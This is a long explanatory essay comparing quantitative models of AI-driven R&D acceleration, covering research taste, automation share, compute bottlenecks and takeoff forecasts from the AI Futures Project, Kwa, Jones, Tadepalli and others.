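Whitfill and Wu's theoretical result shows more clearly why it matters where quality enters the model. If the elasticity is above 1, a software explosion needs λ > β, the usual condition. If it is below 1, throughput has a ceiling, and an explosion needs β to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves, which they consider fairly implausible. But their model treats all labour as equal in quality. Adding a taste multiplier outside their formula changes the second condition to m > β, which doesn't require ideas to get easier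 to find. So their less favourable estimate, if correct, would rule out an explosion driven by more researchers but not one driven by better research choices.

### Forecasts and revisions

With Lifland's parameters, 38% of the December 2025 simulations had taste-only acceleration, and 17% accelerated at least as strongly as the *AI 2027* forecast. Lifland then adjusted the results for the time between the Automated Coder and superintelligence:

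| Time from Automated Coder to superintelligence | Simulations | Lifland's own view |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 year | 26% | 30% |
| Less than 3 years | 43% | 60% |
| Median | 5 years | 2 years |

He adjusted the model's takeoff forecast to be faster, mainly because the simulations leave out automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy, which could sustain a takeoff when software alone would not. He also expected companies with vast amounts of AI labour to move towards research that needs less compute. Kokotajlo made similar adjustments, and his median was 1.5 years. He trusted the model less on takeoff than on the date of the Automated Coder, and thought disputes about how to model takeoff mattered more at this stage than evidence about individual parameters.

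Lifland's own median therefore differs from the simulations mostly because of his judgement about processes that the equations omit. Within the equations, Kwa found that takeoff was very sensitive to the slope of AI's taste. Several other parameters could also stretch takeoff beyond six and a half years, including AI's taste when it automates coding and how much researchers would slow down with a tenth of the compute. Lifland told AXRP that how quickly taste improves as AI becomes more capable is the most important parameter for a fast takeoff, and that almost nobody had studied it publicly.

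The first revision in 2026 mostly concerned coding. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Time horizons had been growing faster than the two forecasters expected, and Kokotajlo was so impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 that he reduced the time horizon he required for an Automated Coder from three years to one. The only change to the takeoff forecasts was a small adjustment to Kokotajlo's parameters, which made his predicted takeoff slightly faster.

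In August 2026 the forecasters reduced their reliance on time horizons by adding two other ways to estimate when the Automated Coder would arrive. One used AI companies' revenue, and the other, which they gave most weight, used how much AI speeds up the companies' programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers twice as fast, that the Automated Coder would correspond to a speed about 20 times normal, and that the excess over normal speed was doubling every five months. At that rate, the excess would grow from 1 to 19 times normal speed in a little over four doublings, or about 21 months.

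They also changed the estimates of taste, after seeing early results from the evaluation later published as TasteVal. Lifland raised his slope from 2.1 to 2.3 and the best human's taste from 3.7 to 4. Brendan Halstead, a co-author who was publishing his own parameters for the first time, chose higher values for both. Kokotajlo kept his earlier estimates, which already had a steeper slope. The last column below applies the formula for successive doublings, with β and the other parameters at Lifland's December values, so it isolates the effect of the taste estimates and is not any forecaster's full result:

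| Forecaster | Slope | Best human's taste | Length of each doubling of taste, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, December 2025 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 120% |
| Lifland, August 2026 | 2.3 | 4 | 107% |
| Halstead, August 2026 | 2.69 | 4.35 | 92% |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | 3 | 4 | 89% |

On these numbers, Lifland's median remains just short of the threshold for taste-only acceleration, while the medians of his two colleagues, who look at the same evidence, are past it.

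Another change in August made the modeled takeoff slower. The original model let AI benefit from better software immediately, but a company that discovers a better training method doesn't have a smarter AI until it has trained one. The new version therefore simulates the training run of the company's leading AI. A delay of a few months makes a modest difference if S doubles every year, but if S could double every week, the AI choosing the experiments would be many doublings out of date. The delay therefore mainly reduces the chance of a very fast takeoff.

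Halstead suspected that the model omits other unavoidable delays, so in a quarter of his simulations he required at least six months between the Automated Coder and AI that matches top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. To allow for automated chip-making, he also capped this interval at two, five or ten years in some simulations and left it uncapped in the rest.

### Doubts about the taste equations

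Kwa's summary ended by listing his uncertainties, including whether taste keeps growing exponentially with standard deviations. He had no idea whether someone nine standard deviations above the median would have research ideas 50 times as good. The model places the superintelligent AI researcher almost exactly nine standard deviations above the median. In a normal distribution, fewer than one person in 10^18 would be that far above it, so no human population could supply an example.

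The builders replied that the upper limit on taste makes the relationship less than exponential near that limit. For the human range, they cited a survey with 12 respondents. The median answers imply that a standard deviation between the 90th percentile and the best researcher is worth 1.01 times as much as one between the median and the best in a laboratory of 1,000 researchers, and 0.95 times as much in a laboratory of 100. These numbers fit the lognormal assumption well, but the builders advised taking them "with a huge grain of salt". The numbers also cover only the first third of the distance to a superintelligent researcher, and as with the best of T experiments, a good fit within the human range is weak evidence of what happens above it.

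Kwa also questioned using an average for the laboratory's research taste. The best few researchers set the direction for everyone else, so they probably contribute more than their share of the headcount. The model's developers agreed that another way of combining researchers might be better, and said they had meant to change it but ran out of time. A fully realistic version would have to track how much compute each person or AI controls. It would also have to account for the complementary strengths of people and AI, which the model ignores.

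This objection affects the period before full automation more than the explosion. If the best human already chose all of a laboratory's experiments, AI would add nothing through taste until it surpassed that person. Using the average instead gives the laboratory a 3.4-fold gain by the time AI matches that person. After that, AI makes all the choices under either assumption, and m and β determine whether progress accelerates. Using the average therefore probably makes the model progress too fast toward the Superhuman AI Researcher, but it doesn't change the condition for taste-only acceleration.

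The boundary between taste and throughput is also uncertain. Kwa suggested that coding ability and research taste might be two ends of one spectrum, from small tasks to large ones. He added that a superhuman researcher might learn to run each experiment with less compute, or coordinate work better to reduce duplication. The throughput formula doesn't capture these gains because the forecasters estimated it by considering what human researchers would do with more labour or compute. Kwa wasn't sure whether including them would differ from adjusting taste.

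A reader of the announcement raised a more basic problem, arguing that taste is a set of rules of thumb about which experiments are worth running, rather than a general ability that comes with a smarter model. On this view, researchers can learn these rules only from the results of experiments, their own or other people's. Reading every textbook gives AI a good start, but the rules become less reliable as research moves on to new methods and larger models. Thinking longer about each experiment also helps, though the reader suspected that the benefit falls off quickly without new results.

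If that is right, taste depends partly on throughput, so limited compute would also limit taste. With X fixed, AI would receive new results at a fixed rate while S rose ever faster, so its experience would go out of date faster and faster. An m estimated from AI's benchmark progress in years when compute for experiments was growing rapidly would then be too high for an explosion on fixed hardware. The size of the overestimate depends on how much of the taste learned on one generation of models carries over to the next.

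## The case for leaving quality out (2026)

After summarising the AI Futures Model and its uncertainties, Thomas Kwa built a much smaller model that has no term for research taste. It appeared in February 2026 as METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. He wanted a forecast that readers could understand and that would not shift by decades when one uncertain parameter changed.

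### Dating automation with eight parameters

The model has two equations. Write C for compute and H for the effective compute at which AI can do half of all research tasks:

dS/dt = S^(1−β) × (L/(1−f))^α × C^ζ

f = 1 / (1 + (H/(C × S))^w)

The first equation is the usual law of motion, with human labour L multiplied by the bottleneck formula and compute included as a second input. The exponents α and ζ set how much labour and compute contribute. The second equation is the S-shaped curve for task automation, and w sets its steepness. In Kwa's range for w, effective compute must grow by a factor of 4.5 to 67 to raise automation from 50% to 73%, and by a factor of about 1,000 to 240 million to raise it from 50% to 99%.

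Kwa deliberately made three assumptions that slow the forecast: AI approaches 100% of research work but never reaches it, surplus automated work cannot make up for a shortage of human work, and there is no accelerating trend in time horizons. The model starts with S growing fivefold a year in January 2026. A fourth assumption, an elasticity of 1 between labour and compute, speeds up the forecast. Kwa thinks this matters little, since the ratio of labour to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold over the period.

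Kwa's median date for 99% automation is late 2032 in the summary and mid-2032 in the list of findings. By 2035, research output is 300 to 3,000 times its starting level and S has risen at least a thousandfold in most simulations. Much of the rise in output comes from hardware. On Kwa's assumptions, compute grows roughly a thousandfold by 2035, which at mid-range values multiplies research output by more than 100 even without any gain from automation.

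The projected date of 99% automation is fairly stable. It is 2034 even with β at 0.9, near the top of its range, and Kwa found that only slow automation combined with a high β would push it past 2036. One of the AI Futures Model's builders thought Kwa's model gave an implausibly high probability of 99% automation before 2040. Kwa replied that their own overall view was less certain than the model's output.

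Kwa prefers to estimate the automated share of research, f, from how much AI already speeds it up. In the discussion of the note, Kwa supposed that AI did at most 20% of the work at the start of 2025 and 37.5% a year later, the latter based on a 1.6x speedup. On the S-shaped curve, the odds f/(1−f) grow by a constant factor each year if effective compute also grows by a constant factor. The odds rose from 0.25 to 0.6 in that year, and at that rate they would reach 99 to 1, or 99% automation, in late 2031. But the 1.6 came from an out-of-date figure on the AI Futures Project's website that should have been 1.8, and correcting it moves the date to early 2030. These inputs are guesses too, though a company could measure them.

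### Why the forecast stops at automation

Kwa presents the model as a forecast of when AI will automate coding or research, not of how long superintelligence will take after that. As in the basic model, once AI can do a task adequately, further gains in quality have no effect. Kwa stops the simulations at 99.9999% automation. At that point in the model, a laboratory with 10,000 people would have the effective labour of ten billion, whether its AI was barely competent or far better than any person.

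The AI Futures Model suggests that leaving quality out is harmless early on but a serious omission later. By the time AI matches the best researcher, taste alone gives a laboratory a 3.4-fold gain. In Kwa's model, 99% automation multiplies labour by 100, but this raises research output only about 2.6 times at mid-range values of α.

The omission also affects whether progress can accelerate. If staff and hardware stop growing when f is close to 1, the growth rate of S is proportional to S^(wα−β). The largest value of wα in Kwa's ranges is 0.23 and the smallest value of β is 0.3, so progress slows in every simulation. Because a software intelligence explosion cannot happen in this model, its absence from the results is not evidence against one.

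### Reasons for the omission, and replies

Kwa regards early research taste as an extension of the planning that coding already involves. Deciding which part of a program to rewrite first is a small version of deciding which experiment to run first. If so, a separate variable for taste would partly count the same skill twice. This is plausible for tasks that take hours or days. But a programmer usually finds out quickly whether a plan worked, while a poor research direction can use up months of compute before anyone notices. The argument also covers only the skill that AI needs to replace people. Kwa says the model ignores "late" taste, which is the part that matters after automation.

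A second argument is that nobody has evidence about research ability far above the human range. A modeller who shares Kwa's doubts about extrapolating that far may prefer not to choose a value for the taste exponent m. But leaving the term out is equivalent to setting m to zero, which means that no improvement in AI's judgement makes an experiment more informative. Zero is the lowest plausible value, unless smarter AI chooses worse experiments.

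Leaving quality out is acceptable if the aim is to show how much would happen even without better judgement, which is how Kwa uses the result. It gives a reasonable lower bound on the speed of progress, but a poor central estimate for anyone who needs to prepare for a fast takeoff.

Kwa's remaining reason is that complicated models are more sensitive to their assumptions, easier to overfit and harder to understand. No one can test the extra parameters for research taste against the past, because AI did little research before 2025 and superhuman taste has never existed. One reader replied that making a model more precise doesn't make the world more certain, and that precise models encourage overconfidence. The comment was about time horizons, but it applies equally to taste. Kwa thought modellers shouldn't artificially widen a model's error bars, and should instead decide whether a missing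 factor is worth including.

A modeller could include quality by multiplying research output by (C × S)^m, which adds only one parameter if taste is measured relative to its present level. Once f is close to 1, progress on fixed hardware would then accelerate if wα + m is greater than β. At the middle of Kwa's ranges, wα is about 0.07 and β is 0.65, so m would have to exceed 0.58. If β were 0.3, m would have to exceed only about 0.23, which is below the AI Futures Project's median of 0.248. This version doesn't model how AI replaces researchers of differing ability, but it makes the assumption about quality explicit and lets readers change it.

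### What perfect researchers could add

Economists have a more substantial reason to expect little from quality, because the steps AI does not improve limit the overall pace. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, a chapter for a 2026 book on transformative AI, Benjamin Jones (2025) worked out how much even infinitely capable AI could add. (Charles Jones, who proposed the law of motion, is a different economist.) Benjamin Jones took the phrase "marginal returns to intelligence" from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

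In Jones's model, a laboratory has a fixed budget and divides it between machines and people so as to make the fastest progress. Machines, which include AI, do some tasks and people do the rest. Suppose machines take a third of the budget, close to the non-labour share of research spending in American and OECD data, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is 0.5. If machines become infinitely good at the tasks they already do, progress speeds up by a factor of

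(1 − 1/3)^(−1/(1−σ)) = (2/3)^(−2) = 2.25

The laboratory no longer needs to spend anything on machine tasks, so it can buy 1.5 times as much human work. Abundant machine work also partly makes up for scarce human work, which raises the gain from 1.5 to 2.25. If AI does only half of the machine tasks, and the rest need microscopes, particle accelerators and other equipment that does not improve, the limit on the gain falls to 1.44. Tadepalli's ceiling has the same form, with the share of tasks in place of the share of spending.

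AI can also take over more of the human tasks. Let h be the share of today's human tasks that people still do, and let machines become g times as productive. If machines start with half of all tasks, Jones's formula becomes

speedup = [(2 − h)/(3√g) + 2h/3]^(−2)

| Share of human tasks that AI takes over | Machines no better | 10 times better | 100 times better | Infinitely better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
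| None | 1 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.25 |
| A quarter | 1.2 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 4 |
| Half | 1.4 | 4.1 | 6.8 | 9 |
| 90% | 2.0 | 14 | 59 | 225 |
| 99% | 2.2 | 21 | 188 | 22,500 |
| All | 2.25 | 22.5 | 225 | No limit |

Jones concludes that the range of tasks AI can do usually matters more than how well it does them. A tenfold acceleration requires AI to take over about half of human tasks, however capable it is. If more than half of those tasks require manual work or laboratories, a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could not produce that acceleration.

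In the bottom row, AI already does all the human tasks, so further automation is impossible, but making AI ten times better makes progress ten times as fast. Jones's model therefore supports leaving quality out of a forecast of when automation happens, but not out of a forecast of what follows. The model also treats AI's productivity as given, so Jones calculates a one-time speedup and does not include faster research improving the AI.

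Jones bases the elasticity of 0.5 on his earlier study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which covered hundreds of scientific and technical fields. The study compared teams of people with different abilities, so applying its result to machines is an extrapolation. Jones also points out that a computer takes a minute to invert a matrix that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not sped up nearly as much. This is good evidence that speeding up one narrow task has limited value, but weaker evidence about judgement, because arithmetic doesn't help an economist decide which question to ask.

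### Whether better choices escape the bottleneck

Jones expects the effect of superintelligence to differ greatly between fields. It could speed up progress enormously in pure mathematics or software design, where nearly all the work is thinking, but only modestly in drug development or particle physics. AI research shares features with both groups, since its product is software but its experiments need expensive compute.

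Ho and Whitfill guessed that compute takes two-thirds of OpenAI's research budget. At that share, if smarter AI could not improve the compute part, Jones's formula would limit the total speedup to 2.25 times, even after AI had replaced every researcher. With the AI Futures Model's median elasticity of 0.87, the limit would be about 22 times.

These limits assume that the tasks are separate, so that doing one better never makes another more valuable. That assumption can fail in drug development. Suppose clinical trials take half the budget and one drug candidate in ten succeeds. With σ at 0.5, making all other work infinitely good and free would speed up progress at most fourfold. But if better judgement raised the success rate from one in ten to one in two, the same trials would produce five times as many drugs, though no trial would finish sooner. Jones's model could represent this only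 as a rise in the productivity of the trials. The disagreement is again over whether taste belongs inside or outside the formula for experiment throughput, and estimating the bottleneck's severity cannot settle it.

Cunningham and colleagues include bottlenecks like these in the feedback loop and add two that growth models often omit. One is the compute for running AI. If a smarter model needs much more compute to do better research, slow growth in that compute weakens the effect of each gain in quality. The other is data, which laboratories need to turn better algorithms into more capable AI. A laboratory that lacks data could struggle to build a better model even if its research judgement is excellent.

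### Diminishing returns to intelligence itself

In 2026, several writers argued instead that thinking itself has diminishing returns, even when nothing else holds it back. They were partly trying to explain why no explosion had followed after AI became superhuman at some kinds of mathematics.

*The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (Mukunda, 2026) starts with the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about fluid flow that had been open since the 1930s until OpenAI's models solved it in 88 hours. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expects such progress to continue. Mukunda objects that the more anyone knows, the harder it becomes to learn more. Growth models already include this effect as idea difficulty, β. It slows the progress expected from a given amount of research, but it does not imply that a better researcher has little advantage over a worse one working on the same problems.

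Naam (2026) estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that, on current data, the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If the threshold is θ × r = 1, as in the basic model, θ × r is now between 0.1 and 0.2. He also argues that gains in capability produce successively smaller speedups in research, and that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more money and compute. He acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be making the same mistake.

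Kwa's model helps to interpret Naam's estimate. At mid-range values and with automation nearly complete, the strength of its loop is wα/β, or about 0.11, so it would have to be nine times stronger to sustain itself. Research output still grows by a factor of hundreds by 2035, mostly because of new hardware, so a weak loop is compatible with very fast progress. Adding the AI Futures Project's median taste exponent raises the strength to (0.07 + 0.25)/0.65, or about 0.5, which is more than four times as high but still below the threshold. The estimated strength of the loop therefore depends heavily on whether the calculation includes better judgement.

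François Chollet, an AI researcher who designs tests of reasoning, made the most direct case against large gains in quality. He describes intelligence as the efficiency with which a mind turns experience into understanding, and argues that it has an upper bound. He compares improving it to making a ball rounder, which has less effect once the ball is nearly a sphere. Chollet thinks the smartest people are already close enough to the bound that further gains would be small. Machines would still have faster processing and better memory, which most growth models count as speed or quantity.

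Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor add that many real problems contain randomness that no intelligence can remove, and that people already perform close to the limit on some of them. If choosing experiments is one of these problems, research taste would level off just above the best human. In Lifland's draft simulation, the value of the best of T experiments levels off in this way when no experiments are much better than the rest.

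The best answer to this argument comes from mathematics. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) recounts the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's observation that AI went from failing at four-digit addition in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem. Until then, nobody had shown that there was so much room for improvement beyond the best mathematicians. Patel thinks AI research resembles mathematics because progress in both comes from persistence and connecting ideas in neighbouring areas, and because researchers can check the results. He expects AI to overtake the best human researchers once it has had enough practice.

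The mathematical results show that in at least one field, the best humans are not near the limit. They are weaker evidence about research taste, because a computer can check a proof with little compute, while testing an idea for training a large model may take a large training run. Some of AI's advantage in mathematics may also come from making more attempts and making each one faster, which growth models can already represent without a quality term.

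Smith also cites a November 2026 report in which METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's progress. Naam had written in September that he saw no sign of acceleration. METR's report relies on Anthropic's internal measure of capability and on data that outsiders cannot examine. Even if the guess is right, faster coding could explain much of AI's contribution.

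### Low returns and unknown returns

The arguments for omission combine two claims that have different consequences for a model. Chollet claims that intelligence above the human level has low returns. A modeller who accepts this should give taste a low ceiling, and could then defend leaving it out. Kwa claims that the returns are unknown, which calls for a range of values.

Setting m to zero instead of using a range gives the wrong answer even if low values are the most likely, because the effect of m changes so much around the threshold. Suppose m is equally likely to be 0, 0.25 or 0.5, and β is 0.315, as in the AI Futures Model. If taste is the only source of feedback, progress slows in the first two cases, but in the third each doubling of taste takes 77% as long as the one before. Leaving taste out of the model would therefore reduce the estimated chance of acceleration from one in three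 to zero.

Evidence could help decide between the claims. If returns are low, AI that is clearly better than people at choosing experiments should get little more from the same compute than the best human researchers do. A large and lasting advantage for the AI would count against Chollet's view, at least for the kind of research tested.

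## Separating what AI can do from how cheaply it does it (autumn 2026)

Kwa's model has no term for quality, while the AI Futures Model multiplies all of a laboratory's output by research taste. In October 2026, Tadepalli, who works at the AI governance institute GovAI, took a third approach in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, which divides AI progress into capability and efficiency. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all (f in the notation used here). Efficiency is how much AI gets done on those tasks per unit of compute. The model counts better work on a task that AI can already do as efficiency, so it includes quality without giving it a separate variable.

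Benjamin Jones had already separated the share of tasks that AI performs from how productive it is at those tasks, but he took both as given. In Tadepalli's model, both improve as AI research advances, which creates a feedback loop.

### Two conditions for an explosion

Software improves by the usual law of motion, with S now standing for the general level of AI software. Two more equations link S back to research:

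1 − f = S^(−μ)

N = k × S^θ

The first equation describes capability. When S rises by 1%, the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by μ%. With μ at 1, doubling S cuts that share from 20% to 10%, and doubling S again cuts it to 5%, but the share never reaches zero. The second equation describes efficiency. N is the AI labour that a fixed stock of chips supplies, measured in equivalent human researchers, and θ determines how fast N grows with S.

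Research needs every task, and extra work on one can only partly make up for a shortage on another. If the laboratory assigns its people and compute where they help most, effective research labour is

E = [f^(1/σ) × N^(1−1/σ) + (1−f)^(1/σ) × L^(1−1/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where L is the human staff and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. At σ = 0.5 this simplifies to

E = 1 / (f²/N + (1−f)²/L)

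The formula applies as long as each automated task gets more labour than each human one. If AI can do so many tasks that its labour per task would be lower than people's, people help with those tasks too, and E is L + N.

For a laboratory with 1,000 researchers and σ at 0.5, effective research labour is:

| AI labour (N) | AI can do 90% of tasks | 99% | 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 11,000 | 11,000 | 11,000 |
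| 100,000 | 55,000 | 101,000 | 101,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 93,000 | 926,000 | 1,001,000 |
| No limit | 100,000 | 10 million | 1 billion |

From each row of the first column to the next, AI becomes cheaper to run but cannot do any new tasks. The first tenfold increase in AI labour multiplies research effort by five, and the second by less than two. The gains shrink because 1,000 people still do the other 10% of the tasks, and for the same reason no further increase in AI labour can raise research effort above 100,000.

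Along the top row, AI learns new tasks but becomes no cheaper to run, and research effort doesn't change. The chips supply the work of 10,000 researchers no matter how many tasks the AI can do, so each new task takes compute away from the old ones.

A software intelligence explosion therefore requires two conditions:

efficiency returns = θ × λ/β > 1

capability returns = μ/(1−σ) × λ/β > 1

The first condition is θ × r > 1, the same as when AI does all the research. The second condition requires the human share to shrink fast enough, instead of assuming full automation. It contains 1 − σ because reducing the human share raises the ceiling on research more than proportionally. With σ at 0.5, halving the share quadruples the ceiling.

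The smaller of the two returns determines how strongly progress accelerates in the long run. In Kwa's model, AI labour is unlimited, so only the condition on capability matters, and it fails in every simulation.

### Quality inside a task

Tadepalli wanted to avoid the implication that enough first-year students could replace Alec Radford. The task model avoids it by making some tasks impossible for the students, however many are hired. But within each task, the model still treats an AI that does the task outstandingly well as equivalent to one that does it adequately at a lower cost. Tadepalli acknowledges that the objection to the standard equation still applies, but finds the assumption easier to accept for one task than for research as a whole.

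As with the emails in Davidson's 2023 report, the assumption is reasonable for many tasks but less so for choosing a research direction. Suppose an AI can propose ten directions for what one used to cost. If their values follow an exponential distribution, the best of the ten is worth 2.9 times an average one. Finding a direction worth ten times the average would take about 12,000 proposals, or about 130 under a power law with index 2. The laboratory would still have to recognise the best proposal. A researcher who reliably thinks of directions worth ten times the average is therefore worth far more than ten cheap attempts.

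The model also caps the gain from perfect choices of research direction, because it weights each task by the labour it takes. If choosing directions takes 5% of researchers' time, and σ is 0.61 as in Tadepalli's calibration, an AI with unlimited efficiency at that task would raise research output by only 14%. In the AI Futures Model, a tenfold improvement in research taste raises output tenfold, because a better choice makes all the work that follows more valuable. Tadepalli's tasks don't affect one another in this way, and the paper explicitly leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman research taste.

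Tadepalli measures efficiency by how quickly the compute needed for a fixed level of performance falls. This measure also misses gains that an older model could not match with any amount of compute, an objection *AI 2027* raises against Davidson's estimates. Davidson and Houlden doubled their estimate of returns to allow for such gains. Doing the same here would raise efficiency returns to about 2.1, but it would count some progress twice, because the gains they allowed for included AI learning new tasks.

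### Estimating the automated share from time horizons

Nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks. Anthropic has sorted its own research and development work into 378 categories and rated how far AI has automated each, but has published only totals. Tadepalli instead infers the rate of automation from METR's time horizons.

The method assumes that AI can do every task up to a certain length, called the time horizon, and none beyond it. The automated share is then the fraction of researchers' working hours spent on tasks shorter than the horizon. Tadepalli assumes that above four hours, task lengths follow a power law, in which the share of hours spent on tasks longer than T falls as T^(−1.31). Each doubling of the horizon then multiplies the share left to humans by 2^(−1.31), or about 0.40. If that share starts at 50%, it falls to 20% after one doubling, 8% after two and 3% after three.

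METR's time horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software and the rest to larger amounts of training compute, which a software explosion would not have. To get the capability returns, the calculation compares the software part with the growth in research staff:

capability returns = (1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / (0.39 × 0.86) ≈ 3.45

Here 1.93 is the annual growth rate of the time horizon, 0.86 is that of staff at leading laboratories (both in natural logarithms), and 0.39 is 1 − σ. Each doubling of the research done so far divides the human-only share by about 2.5 and raises the ceiling on research 11-fold, though a twofold rise would be enough.

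The exponent of 1.31 comes from only 15 tasks, those longer than four hours among 96 that people had completed under timed conditions. Including tasks of one to four hours lowers it to 0.52, so each doubling of the horizon removes only 30% of the remaining work. Capability returns would be about 1.4 with either this lower exponent or σ set to zero, and would fall below the threshold, to 0.5, only with both pessimistic assumptions.

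Newer data on time horizons change the estimate only slightly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which would raise the estimate to 4.1. It also puts the horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours, which is a bigger problem for the method because the longest task used to fit the power law took people 18.5 hours. The calculation now depends on how much research work consists of tasks longer than any in the sample.

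A task's length is also an imperfect measure of its difficulty. A senior researcher might choose the next project in an afternoon, so the method would count this choice as automated long before a week of routine programming. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which AI designed new evaluations for METR's researchers, who considered none of them useful. METR's tasks are also tidier than most real work. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI does worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when scoring is holistic instead of automatic.

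Anthropic's published totals allow a rough check. Between March and August 2026, the share of its research and development work that AI finished with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26%. At Tadepalli's rates, with software and compute both growing, it would have risen to about 65%. The slower pace implies capability returns of about 1, which is at the threshold. This is a weak test because it covers only five months at one company, and AI may be able to do tasks that Anthropic still gives to people. But the gap suggests that capability returns of 3.45 could be much too high.

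### How fast AI gets cheaper to run

For efficiency, Tadepalli combines four estimates of how quickly the compute needed for a fixed result has fallen:

| Estimate | Improvement per year | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Running open-weight models on graduate-level science questions | 3.2 times | 1/2 |
| Training language models | 2.7 times | 1/6 |
| Training image-recognition models | 2.5 times | 1/6 |
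| Training language models, counting only gains that don't depend on scale | 1.1 times | 1/6 |

The average efficiency gain is a factor of about 2.5 a year. Research staff grew by a factor of about 2.4 a year, so the returns to efficiency research are the ratio of the natural logs of these factors, 0.92/0.86, or 1.07. Each doubling of the research done so far therefore makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the doubling needed to keep pace.

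The first estimate is the only one that measures the compute for running AI, which determines how much AI labour the chips supply. Used alone, it would give returns of 1.36, while the last estimate alone would give 0.10. The last estimate comes from a study that retrained older designs with and without particular innovations, and attributed most of a 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023 to changes whose benefit grows with the size of the training run. Such gains might stop if the hardware stayed fixed. Leaving this estimate out would raise the returns from 1.07 to about 1.24.

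Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version of this problem, in which better algorithms help only until compute becomes the limit, and progress on fixed hardware then stops. But they also suggest that laboratories may have found algorithms suited to large computers because their computers kept getting larger. Researchers with a fixed supply of chips would have reason to look for other kinds of algorithms.

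### Simulations and omissions

Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, varying all the inputs:

| | Central estimate | Median of simulations | 95% range | Above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Smaller of the two | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.44–2.21 | 49% |

Both conditions hold in 49% of the simulations. Only the capability condition holds in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in the remaining 7%. The 49% is the share of draws from ranges chosen to cover the published evidence, and different ranges would give a different share. Tadepalli cautions that it is not the probability of an explosion.

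The finding that efficiency is the tighter constraint is more robust. Efficiency returns are the lower of the two in 80% of simulations. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing all five other inputs would remove 24%. Explosions occur in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

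Tadepalli concludes that a government wanting to slow AI progress should target efficiency first. In the model, at the central estimate, lowering efficiency returns by about 6% would prevent an explosion however fast capability improved. But that conclusion depends on treating superhuman judgement as a cost saving. If better judgement makes the rest of research more productive, lowering efficiency returns might not be enough.

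The model includes only the compute that runs AI researchers. It leaves out training new models and running experiments, which take up most of laboratories' compute. A shortage of experiments therefore can't slow progress in the model, although *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* identified it as a possible obstacle. Tadepalli mentions an alternative calculation that counts experiment compute as a research input. Research inputs then grow by a factor of about 3.2 a year instead of 2.4, and with the same efficiency progress, returns to research fall from 1.07 to 0.8. The simulations use the 3.2 figure only as the upper end of a range.

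In Tadepalli's equations, meeting both conditions also sends S to infinity in finite time. Ord argues that this can't happen unless the time each cycle of the feedback loop takes rapidly approaches zero.

### Ideas within AI's reach

Cunningham and Shetty's *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, from earlier in 2026, gives better reasoning a more central role. It compares AI agents to apple-picking robots that are cheap and fast but can reach only the lower branches. Better AI is like a taller robot, which can pick apples that no number of shorter robots could reach.

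Let q be the share of possible improvements within AI's reach, and let P and G be the amounts of searching done by people and by AI agents. One unit of searching finds 63% of the remaining improvements that the searcher can reach. Then

share of improvements left = e^(−P) × (1 − q + q × e^(−G))

However large G becomes, the term in brackets can't fall below 1 − q. People can reach everything, so e^(−P) keeps falling.

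Suppose AI can reach 60% of the improvements, and a given sum of money buys five times as much searching from agents as from people. Starting from an untouched problem, each would find:

| Budget (1 buys one unit of human searching) | Found by people | Found by agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 18% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 39% | 55% |
| 1 | 63% | 60% |
| 2 | 86% | 60% |

The agents are ahead at small budgets, but people overtake them at a budget of about 0.9. A second run of the same agents finds almost nothing new, so two agents can do worse than two people even when one agent is as good as one person. A sensible laboratory uses agents until their returns fall to the human level, then goes back to paying people. Each new generation of AI produces a jump in progress and then stops helping, whereas in the standard models better AI speeds up research permanently.

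Cunningham and Shetty illustrate the difference between low and high branches with a public contest to train a small language model, NanoGPT, as quickly as possible. One human contribution, a new training method called Muon, cut the time by 21%, and developers of much larger models have since adopted it. Two contributions from AI systems used standard programming techniques and saved about 1% each. Cunningham and Shetty estimate very loosely that, before they stopped finding improvements, the agents of March 2026 could advance a well-optimised algorithm by as much as a professional could in a week to a month.

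In July, METR (2026) tested the prediction on NanoGPT by measuring the budget at which people become a better investment than agents. It estimated that human contributors need about $2,500 of labour for each 1% improvement. The best agents were more cost-effective than people up to budgets of around $3,000, and then their progress levelled off. Two older models made no real progress. The apple-picking model predicts this pattern, which counts against the idea that many cheap attempts can replace one good one. But the test covered only one problem, and the technology news site The Decoder points out that it included none of the stronger models released since, such as Claude Opus 5.

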